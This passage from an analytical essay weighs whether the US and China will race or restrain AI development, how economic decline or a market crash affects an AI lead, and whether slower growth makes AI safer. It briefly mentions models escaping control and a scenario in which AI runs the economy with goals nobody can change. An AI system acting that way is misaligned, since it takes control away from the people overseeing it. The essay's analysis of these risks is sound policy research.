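That conclusion depends on a country being unable to reduce the danger by holding back alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend the 2013 model by letting the harm from a disaster be greater than the benefit of winning. If a country in their model pauses, it may still win, and its AI would then be safe. Racing brings a 15% risk of disaster if the racer wins. When the countries are equally capable and losing is worth nothing, their formulas give three outcomes:

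- If a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each country pauses even if the other races.

Unequal countries may respond differently to the same danger. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike. When a disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses because it has a lot to lose from a disaster, while the follower races because it sees its best chance to overtake. Opponents of a unilateral American slowdown fear this outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

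Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see the danger as great enough to justify restraint. Their evidence includes open letters from 2023, opinion polls, the first AI safety summit and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of it is more than two years old, and Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 is evidence against their view. Anthony Aguirre, one of the paper's authors, supports a ban on superintelligence. The calculation does not depend on this reading of politics, but it assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which favors restraint.

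### Restraint when rivals can respond

Developers face the same choice with every new model and can respond to what their rivals did last time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can set their development speed at any moment to anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

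They find that rivals can pace themselves without a government or a treaty if the danger is great enough. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At medium risk, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, because even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

The boundaries also depend on α, how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β, how strongly its rival's capability lowers them. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1, so a risk of 0.4 allows only racing. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.75, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the same risk allows pacing.

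Faster safety research helps here because firms give up less speed to stay safe. Stafford and colleagues warn about a different kind of progress, which makes a particular dangerous system more tempting to deploy. Research that lets developers go faster at the same level of safety should therefore make restraint easier, but partial fixes to a system that rivals are choosing not to deploy might not.

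Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that temporarily hide their newest models. At medium risk, pacing lasts only if rivals find out soon enough, since a firm racing in secret could otherwise build a large lead before anyone responded. This supports Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, as long as rivals can learn what the evaluators find.

Openness therefore helps in this model, though it usually hurts in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), where teams make a single choice and cut precautions when they know a rival is close. In a longer contest, firms also need to know whether their rivals are keeping to the safe speed. The United States and China might therefore gain more from inspections for forbidden training runs than from revealing exactly how capable their best models are, though the two would be hard to separate.

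Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation is harder when countries believe AGI is close. In a longer version of their game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn money from ordinary AI while they wait. In the prisoner's dilemma from the table above, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, caution is stable when it earns a country about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn 1 more. Developers often earn more by releasing models sooner, so caution might earn less before AGI arrives, which would weaken cooperation however far away AGI is.

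*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models an AI race in which shared risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI accumulate over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as a single player, but American companies also race one another. Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI or Google, and the gap between them is often smaller than the gap with China. In the 2013 formula, the smaller gap limits how safe the leader can be. A national lead over China therefore gives American developers little room for caution unless a common rule stops them from cutting safety to get ahead of one another. Roussel and colleagues add that elections can distort a country's choices, because a president who faces voters within four years may care more about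 quick results than about the country's long-term interest.

Spying can shrink a leader's advantage. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a fixed capability, but a follower that steals an AI model gains from the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A leader that expects theft has less reason to cut precautions for speed, since part of any gain would go to its rival. But it also has less time to spend on safety, so the overall effect could go either way.

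*Racing to the Precipice* cannot show the value of delay, because its teams choose once and safety takes the same effort whenever the race happens. If a slower race gives researchers time to find precautions that take less effort, the same lead allows more safety. Fudenberg and Koh let safety improve over time, but at a rate fixed in advance, so developers in their model cannot move staff or computing power from capability to safety. Neither model can show whether slower economic growth would bring useful delay.

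The lead and the risk are also hard to measure. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from about three months to eight, depending on the model and the test. If full precautions take ten months and China's enmity is 0.6, the leader would choose a 50% chance of disaster with a three-month lead and no risk with an eight-month lead. Real developers also cannot choose an exact level of risk, because nobody can measure the probability that a new model will escape control.

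Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, but governments may well disagree. Suppose both think a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, but one puts the probability of disaster at 20% and the other at 1%. The first would hold back if the second did. The second would race whatever the first did, so the first would expect this and race too. So evidence of danger can turn the race into a stag hunt only if both governments believe it.

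## Does a declining economy lose the lead in AI?

Game theorists usually take each country's AI capability as given, but many other people think the economy determines it. In this view, a country in economic decline has less money for chips, power plants, research and skilled people, so it builds weaker AI and its rival takes the lead. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, makes a version of this argument about a stock market crash. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that American leadership depends partly on capital markets staying resilient.

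The claim that a declining economy loses the lead in AI assumes that economic output provides money, that the money buys chips, energy, research and talent, that these produce frontier models, and that having better models than a rival amounts to a lead. If any of these assumptions is weak, a country's economy can decline without the country losing its lead, or grow while the country loses it.

### Output and the money spent on AI

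Suppose that country A produces $30 trillion a year and spends 2% of it on AI, while country B produces $20 trillion and spends 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China.

| Hypothetical case | A spends | B spends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $600 billion | $100 billion | 6 to 1 |
| A's economy shrinks by 5% | $570 billion | $100 billion | 5.7 to 1 |
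| A's economy shrinks by 5% and a market crash halves the share it spends on AI | $285 billion | $100 billion | About 2.9 to 1 |

A 5% fall in output would be worse than the US recession of 2008 and 2009, but it would hardly change the ratio. A's economy would have to shrink by more than half for the fall in output alone to change the ratio as much as the crash in the last row. By comparison, US output fell by about a quarter in the Great Depression.

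Relative economic decline also erodes a lead in AI spending slowly. If A's economy grows by 2% a year and B's by 5%, and neither changes the share it spends on AI, A still spends about 4.5 times as much as B after ten years.

AI spending can also rise while the rest of the economy stalls. American growth slowed to an annual rate of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). A government shutdown was partly responsible. An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) found that investment in computers and communications equipment was up 61%, while investment in other equipment had fallen by 17%.

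A sudden cut in spending reduces a country's total compute only gradually, because last year's chips still work. If chips last four years and A has been spending $600 billion a year, one year at $285 billion would leave it with 13% fewer chips than before, and still over five times as many as B. A short slump would therefore do much less harm than a long one.

### Chips, electricity and people

American companies with more money can buy more chips fairly quickly if Nvidia and TSMC can supply them, but export controls and weak domestic production prevent Chinese companies from doing the same. As long as supply is the main limit, a moderate fall in China's income would probably only slightly reduce the number of chips it gets, and a boom would not quickly bring many more.

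Money still matters to China in the long run, because new chip factories need years of investment. Private investment figures understate China's total spending. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites Stanford University's estimate of $9.3 billion in private Chinese AI investment in 2024. It also cites an estimate that the government spent $900 billion over ten years on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, an average of $90 billion a year across all three fields.

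A country's electricity supply depends more on the power plants and grid it has already built than on current economic growth. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. American companies face slow permits, waits for grid connections and local opposition to data centres. A recession would not obviously make any of these problems worse.

A slowdown outside AI might even make data centres easier to build, because AI companies would face less competition for builders and credit. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that American spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% in a year after adjusting for costs, and that spending on factories fell by 22%. Investment in homes fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes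 to data centres squeezing out home building.

People move for reasons that have little to do with economic growth. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. If the trend of the past ten years continued, China would have twice as many as the United States by 2028. These counts depend heavily on how "top researcher" is defined.

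The United States has relied on immigrants to fill the gap. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) reports that about two thirds of Silicon Valley's technology workers were born abroad, and it calls the loss of foreign talent the main threat to American leadership. Its evidence for a recent fall in foreign talent is thin. The writer, an engineering professor, hears from far fewer foreign students than before, and colleagues report the same. It also cites newspaper reports that more Chinese-born engineers are leaving American companies for well-paid jobs in China.

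If the decline is real, it happened while the American economy was growing. A rich country can still lose researchers because of visa rules, cuts to university research and better offers in China. The damage would also be delayed, since many immigrant engineers arrive as students and do their most important work years later. By then AI may do much of the research, in which case a shortage of people would matter less than a shortage of chips.

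### The falling cost of catching up

A country that spends less on AI can still stay close to the leader, because matching an existing model takes less compute each year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better methods make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer would need a third of the compute to match today's best model a year from now, and a ninth two years from now.

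This gives a rough way to turn a spending ratio into a lead in time. If B has a sixth of A's compute, it has to wait until methods are six times more efficient, which takes about 20 months. After the 5% recession in the table, the wait is 19 months. After the recession and the crash together, it is about 11. The recession alone shortens A's lead by less than a month, and the two together shorten it by about eight months.

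The calculation assumes that B learns all of A's methods and that both countries put the same share of their spending into training their best model. Actual delays have been shorter than it predicts. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with a tenth or less of GPT-5's training compute, which implies a delay of about two years under the formula, but it nearly matched GPT-5 in less than six months.

Efficiency helps the leader too, but the leader has to pay for failed experiments and for training runs at untried scales, while a follower can copy what worked. A weak economy therefore hurts a country trying to stay ahead more than one trying to stay close behind. If both countries had to halve their AI spending, the gap between them would probably shrink.

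### Earlier leaders in decline

The idea that power follows wealth is much older than AI. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux* (Kennedy, 2023) restates the thesis of Kennedy's 1980s bestseller that a great power's military position depends on its productive strength relative to others. He argues that no country stays first forever because countries grow at different rates. *War and Change in World Politics* (Gilpin, 1981) also traced changes in the world order to uneven growth in power. *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics* (Ikenberry) summarises the argument. A powerful state sets up an international order that suits it, but technology and production then spread to other countries until the leader can no longer support its position.

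Both theories describe relative decline over decades. Kennedy notes that Britain was still the leading power in the early 1880s, when the United States became the world's largest economy. A country can apparently remain the leading power for a generation after a rival's economy overtakes it. The United States leads in AI by a matter of months, so many other things can end that lead long before a slow shift in world output does.

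Kennedy also shows how quickly a judgement about decline can go out of date. When his book appeared in January 1988, the United States looked overstretched and Japan's rise looked certain. Within four years the Soviet Union had collapsed and Japan's economy had stalled. Kennedy admits that the book might have attracted less attention if it had come out in 1991.

Britain's experience before 1914 partly supports the claim that a country in economic decline loses its technological lead. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from about 23% in 1880 to 14% in 1913, while the American share rose from 15% to 32%. Britain fell behind in new industries such as chemicals and electrical equipment. But its economy was still growing, and it did not lack money. In the last years before the war, its investors put roughly as much capital abroad as at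 home. The British chemist William Perkin discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1914 German companies, which hired many more trained chemists, made most of the world's dyes.

The Soviet Union lost ground in computing while its economy, the world's second largest, was growing. It had built one of continental Europe's first electronic computers around 1950. In the late 1960s, the government decided to copy IBM's System/360, first delivered in 1965, instead of relying on its own designs. The Soviet copies arrived in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet factories also had little reason to use computers well, because managers earned rewards for meeting production targets rather than cutting costs.

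Japan is the closest precedent for a market crash. Its main share index fell about 60% between the end of 1989 and August 1992, and decades of slow growth followed. Japanese companies' share of the world semiconductor market fell from about half in 1988 to about a tenth thirty years later. The slump made it harder for these companies to pay for new factories, but there were other causes. A 1986 trade agreement with the United States restricted their sales, South Korean companies made cheaper memory chips, and personal computers shifted demand towards American processors and software. Japan spent around 3% of its output on research throughout this period.

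In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares three industrial revolutions and concludes that diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy, mattered more than its invention. Germany led in chemistry before 1914, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through more of its industries. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses got more out of computers. In Ding's account, the winners had many ordinary engineers who could apply a new technology, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

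Ding's theory is about which country becomes the strongest economy, not which one builds the best technology. If it is right, the country with the best AI models could still fall behind economically. But the theory is based on only three cases, and none involved a technology that could do research to improve itself. A frontier model that sped up every other kind of research would make invention matter more than it did with steam or electricity.

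It is not clear who leads in diffusion. CSIS compares three surveys:

- In July 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65% of American ones, but slightly more American organisations had fully built it into their work.
- In March 2025, use was almost equal, at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America.
- In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4% in China.

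China has a clear advantage in factory robots, while American companies dominate cloud computing. Carollo and colleagues add that most American firms still use AI little or not at all. So in Ding's terms, both countries have most of the contest ahead of them.

### How much does AI add to American growth?

The American economy was growing, not declining, in late 2026. Brown reports that it grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. Prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year before, a sign of too much demand rather than too little. But if most of this growth comes from AI investment, the economy depends on AI at least as much as AI depends on it.

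Estimates of AI's contribution to gross domestic product (GDP) vary widely because economists treat imports differently. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If an American company spends $100 on a server from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $100, and GDP does not change. Counting the investment without subtracting the imports greatly exaggerates AI's contribution.

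The most dramatic figures are for the first half of 2025. CSIS estimates that growth would have been 0.1% without investment in information-processing equipment and software, and Gizmodo reports the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that this investment accounted for 92% of growth. Gizmodo also reports that Goldman Sachs found AI had added "basically zero" to growth over the year. Fortune reports an estimate that AI contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters.

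The disagreement continued in 2026. James Knightley of the bank ING found that technology investment made up 50.2% of growth over the year to the second quarter, before subtracting imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes a paper by Federal Reserve economists who estimate that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth of 2.1%. The contribution would have been larger without imported parts, since net imports of computers and related equipment alone subtracted 0.45 points. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter.

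Furman later made a more useful estimate of how large the economy would have been without the AI boom. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy and assumed that 75% of the extra investment was spent on imports. He estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The boom in AI shares had also made households richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total to 0.6%. Furman warns that this is only one model and that it leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

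His two results are consistent because they measure different things. The 92% is a share of growth over six months and does not account for imports. The 0.6% is a difference in the size of the economy after about two years, and it accounts for the higher interest rates that an AI boom causes.

### What would a crash do?

The United States is much more likely to cut its AI spending because investors lose confidence than because economic output falls. Investors lost some confidence in the fall of 2026. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

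Share prices affect the wider economy mainly through households, who spend less when their wealth stops growing. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if real household wealth stayed flat over 2026, GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower. A 7% fall in the main American share index between June and December would be enough to lower growth by that much.

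Furman's model produces a similar result for a full reversal, in which the data centre boom ends and AI shares lose their gains. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, far short of a recession. A real crash could do more damage if it caused bankruptcies or panic, which a model based on ordinary times may not capture.

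The same reversal would be far more serious for AI. Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, and about 1.3 percentage points of that is above the trend of 2015 to 2022. If spending fell back to the trend, it would roughly halve, as in the hypothetical crash above. American GDP could therefore keep growing while the country lost about half the money behind its lead in compute.

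Some companies would suffer more than others. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta pay for much of their AI with profits from older businesses, though they have also begun to borrow. Anthropic and OpenAI depend far more on outside capital. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, and had committed to about $895 billion in future spending. That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the quarter's rate.

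Research on earlier downturns suggests that a recession's effect on research spending depends heavily on whether firms can borrow. In *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied about 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms that could borrow easily put a larger share of their investment into research in bad times. In firms that struggled to borrow, that share fell sharply in recessions and recovered less in good times. This happened mainly in industries that rely on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as security.

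*Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), by James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen, shows a similar pattern in the United States, where cash flow and share sales strongly affected research spending at young high-technology firms but not at mature ones. The effect was large enough to explain most of the research boom of the 1990s. This evidence suggests that a crash would shift frontier AI from the newer laboratories towards the technology giants. American progress might slow but not end, because Google alone could keep the United States at the frontier.

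The sell-off had not cut off funding for AI by early December 2026. Two weeks after the Nasdaq's worst day, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Investors had become more nervous about AI, but they were still willing to invest in a leading developer.

Chatham House describes how China could gain if investment in American AI dried up. American companies would raise prices, lay off skilled staff and turn to military contracts. Chinese companies would offer cheaper open-weight models to the customers American companies left behind, especially in developing countries. Once a country had built its systems around Chinese AI, switching would be expensive. Chatham House expected the crash to come because models had reached a plateau, but the rapid progress of 2026 has made that premise out of date. Investors could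 still panic over debt, interest rates or profits that arrive too late.

This argument is stronger for market share than for the lead at the frontier. Chinese developers would still lack chips, and they would have less to copy if American laboratories slowed down. A US stock market crash would also directly hurt the developers listed there, including Alibaba and Baidu. CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies on American exchanges.

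The dot-com crash is also evidence that a burst bubble need not end a country's lead in a technology. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and hundreds of internet companies failed. But Amazon and Google survived, later companies used the fibre-optic cables that bankrupt firms had laid, and the United States came to dominate the internet. However, the United States had no rival only three months behind it in 2000. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades, so a long slump would leave less of value this time.

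### China's slowdown

A country can gain ground in AI while its economy struggles, as China has since 2021. House prices and construction slumped that year and have not recovered. By official figures, prices across the economy fell each year from 2023 to 2025, and the population has shrunk every year since 2022. Over the same period, Chinese developers went from having no equivalent to ChatGPT to trailing the best American models by about three months.

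China's economy has slowed, but it has not shrunk. The government reported growth of about 5% in both 2024 and 2025, though some outside economists believe the true figure is much lower. China is therefore poor evidence about what happens when an economy shrinks. It does show that a country can catch up in AI despite a deep property slump and falling prices.

The property slump may even have helped China's AI industry, since it gives the government a strong reason to favour AI as another source of growth. According to CSIS, China has used investment in technology and manufacturing to offset the fall in property, and savers have turned to shares because real estate no longer looks safe. In 2025, 114 companies raised $37 billion by listing in Hong Kong. Brookings reports that China's total spending on research and development now equals America's.

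The slowdown could also hurt China's AI industry. Local governments provide about 80% of state support for industry and have long relied on selling land to developers. Their income from land sales fell by over 40% between 2021 and 2024. If the property market stays weak, they will have less to spend on AI companies and data centres.

Falling prices also reduce the profits that companies could invest. CSIS blames subsidies for drawing too many firms into the same industries, and reports that total profits in electric vehicles fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024. AI developers that give their models away face similar pressure. Low profits also keep share prices down. In January 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, about 27% of Nvidia's value, so Chinese companies can raise much less than American ones by selling shares.

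Weak prices and a weak currency matter most for what China buys abroad. China pays its engineers and electricity suppliers in yuan, which still buys plenty of both labor and power. But it needs dollars for foreign chips and chipmaking tools, and China's economy, measured in dollars, fell relative to America's after 2021. Export controls already limit these purchases, so a strong currency helps China less than it would help other importers.

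Ageing is the slowest-acting factor. A shrinking workforce will reduce growth and raise pension spending for decades, but a frontier laboratory needs only thousands of people, and China can expect to keep its present researchers for most of their careers. Meanwhile, a shortage of workers gives factories and hospitals a good reason to adopt AI, and according to Ding's theory, such adoption is how a country gains from the technology.

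### Growth may follow AI

Strong economies and strong AI could go together because AI makes economies grow. Kennedy and Gilpin both treated new technology as a cause of economic strength as well as a result of it. If AI drives growth more than growth drives AI, a country that neglected AI would decline economically afterwards, which is the reverse of the usual warning that economic decline comes first.

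Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on total American productivity appears small so far, and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before companies used generative AI. Furman thinks a small effect is starting to show but calls the signs debatable. AI has so far added to growth mainly through data centre construction and spending by richer shareholders, and both could disappear in a crash.

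Forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity differ widely. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. It also quotes Anthropic's estimate from late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity for a decade. The estimates use different measures of productivity, but that explains only part of the gap between them. Both came before the models of 2026, which can do much longer tasks.

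Even under the higher forecast, output would not be the main source of a lead. An extra 1.8% of growth a year for ten years makes an economy about 20% larger. In the hypothetical, if only A gained and it kept spending 2% of its output on AI, the spending ratio would rise from 6 to 1 to about 7.2 to 1. Investors could reverse that increase within a few months if they changed their minds.

Recursive self-improvement could change this. If AI did most research and much other work, output might grow many times faster than economists now expect, and a country could spend the gains on more chips, so its economy and its AI would grow together. Until then, American leadership in AI depends less on economic growth than on whether investors keep paying for compute, China remains short of chips, and talented people still want to work in the United States.

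## Should economic decline be allowed to run its course?

Economic decline erodes a lead in AI only slowly, so a country might accept some of it if slower growth made AI safer. People who discuss this idea often mix up three proposals:

1. **Not rescuing.** The government lets a recession or a fall in AI shares continue, without cutting interest rates, spending more or lending to troubled companies.
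2. **Slowing growth on purpose.** The government makes the whole economy grow more slowly so that AI does too.
3. **Slowing AI alone.** The economy keeps growing while law or agreement limits frontier models, as in Dario Amodei's pacing plan.

Slowing the whole economy is a very expensive way to slow AI. Jason Furman estimates that data centres and their equipment take about 2.5% of American output. If that share stayed the same, the country would lose $40 of output for every $1 cut from data centres.

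Refusing to rescue AI companies is much milder than letting the whole economy decline, because a government can do so and still use its ordinary tools against unemployment. In November 2025, for example, White House adviser David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI after an OpenAI executive raised the idea of a government "backstop" for the company's borrowing.

### Would slower growth give safety researchers more time?

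Yudkowsky (2013) asked this question in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, where "FAI" means friendly AI, or AI with goals that are good for people. Twelve years later, he co-wrote a book calling for a ban on superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's argument rests on a difference between research that can be divided among many people and serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before. He thought that developers could build unsafe AI by combining many separate advances and adding computing power, but that safety needed a long chain of insights. Economic growth pays for more researchers and computers in both fields, but unsafe AI gains more from them.

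Suppose that building powerful AI takes 1,000 researcher-years of work that any number of people can share, and that making it safe takes 20 years of work that must be done in sequence, so hiring more safety researchers would not speed it up. With 50 AI researchers, both are finished after 20 years. If a richer world hires 100, the AI is finished after ten years, when the safety work is only half done.

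Yudkowsky therefore preferred a world where unsafe AI arrives in 2055 to one where it arrives in 2035. He asked whether a good person should pass up chances to speed growth, but he did not propose slowing it on purpose, which he thought would have very small effects and often be risky. A commenter on *If tech progress might be bad, what should we tell people about it?* noted that Yudkowsky later gave central banks advice on raising growth, and was unsure whether he had changed his mind.

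Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under the 2013 post that the argument depended on a long list of claims. He gave none of them more than a 50% chance of being true, and gave less than a 1% chance to all of them being true together. Even if they were all true, he thought growth would do little harm. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one path to it into many steps and ignoring the other paths. That is a fair warning about the 1% figure, but it does not show that growth has a large effect.

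Christiano has also argued that faster progress speeds up dangerous technologies and the means of coping with them at almost the same rate. If the world of 1800 had suddenly reached the level of 1900, people would have had a much better century, and later events would simply have come 100 years earlier. He thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters far more than the overall speed. If so, a slump would hurt people now and do little for the long-term future.

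Another commenter pointed out that economic growth and technological progress can move in opposite directions. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. In the United States in 2025, AI investment boomed while other kinds of business investment fell, which fits this objection.

Yudkowsky's premise about safety research has also weakened. In 2013 he expected the research to look like mathematics, but much of it now consists of experiments on existing models, and these go faster with more people and more chips. If Amodei is right that researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023, safety work partly depends on progress in AI itself. Laws, inspections and treaties still mostly have to be developed one step at a time, and money does little to speed them up, so a delay would probably help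 governments more than laboratories.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for the wealth that AI might bring. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society should keep using the AI as long as

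δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each, so v is about 6. If the risk is 1% a year, its cost is 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12%, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

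As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. With a 1% risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones prefers values of γ above 1.

| γ | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
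| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

In a second version, society takes the whole risk once, at the start, in exchange for 10% growth instead of the 2% it would have without AI. With γ at 2, the gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below 4.9%. Infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because there is a ceiling on how much consumption can improve a life. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit with 10% growth would rise to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live.

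The model can support slowing AI alone, but not letting the whole economy slump, because Jones compares AI-driven growth with ordinary growth, not with decline. A slump would make the gamble on AI look better. With γ at 2, the value of life is v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. If consumption fell by 10%, v would fall from 6 to 5.3, and the highest yearly risk worth accepting would rise from 1.67% to 1.89%. Jones also notes that poor people have more reason than rich people to take such a gamble.

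Jones leaves safety research out of the model, but says it may be best to delay AI until researchers have lowered the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model and, after a correction in August 2025, finds that pausing is best in some cases.

His figures also imply that people should pay a lot for safety. Americans' choices about risk put the value of a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, roughly a year of US output per person. A rich country can afford to spend much more on safety than a country in a slump.

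### The dangers of standing still

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, they argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run. Aschenbrenner also wrote *Situational Awareness*, but their argument in the paper is about technology in general and does not depend on the United States beating China.

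The argument starts from "state risk", the danger from existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons. Each level of technology carries some risk per year, and faster progress means fewer years at each level. If a dangerous level carries a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 5% over 50 years and about 2.5% over 25. Permanently stopping progress at that level would make a catastrophe certain eventually. If no later level is ever safe enough, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster cannot make it more likely.

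As people get richer, they also give up more consumption for safety, so the yearly risk first rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that it can arise even when every new technology is more dangerous than the last, if extra consumption loses value fast enough (γ above 1) and a society can reduce the risk by spending all its extra output on safety.

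The gain is small in their own example. They set today's risk at about 0.1% a year and calculate a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

AI better fits Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second category, "transition risk", which is the danger of developing a new technology rather than of living with it afterwards. If each step carries a fixed risk, going faster does not change the total risk, though never taking a step avoids the risk of that step. If taking several steps at once is more dangerous than taking them in sequence, going faster can increase the total risk. Their 2025 revision concludes that, with both kinds of risk included, the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

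Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Growth helps in their model partly because it brings strict regulation sooner, and they warn that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit. Some readers have still taken the result as a case against any pause. 2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), a business blog post, concludes that people "outrun" risk instead of eliminating it by waiting.

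Delaying AI is therefore worthwhile if it reduces AI risk by more than it increases other risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce AI risk by about 1%. Its figures for other dangers come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001% a year, and natural risks at a tenth of that.

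If AI risk is 10% and a year's delay removes a hundredth of it, the delay reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is 100 times Ord's yearly figure for nuclear war, but only equal to the total yearly risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics much higher, at about 1 in 30 over a century, or 0.03% a year. On his figures, a delay is worth it, but by less than a factor of 100.

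By this comparison, slowing AI alone is better than slowing the whole economy. Society can keep developing vaccines and other protections while AI development is slowed, whereas a general slump would delay those protections too.

Rivalry is another problem for the Kuznets curve. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier version of the paper, objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. The United States and China could spend their extra wealth on racing. Growth also fails to bring safety in one scenario from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where AI runs the economy with goals that nobody can change, and the yearly risk of extinction keeps rising with consumption because nobody corrects for it.

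### Do declining powers step back or fight?

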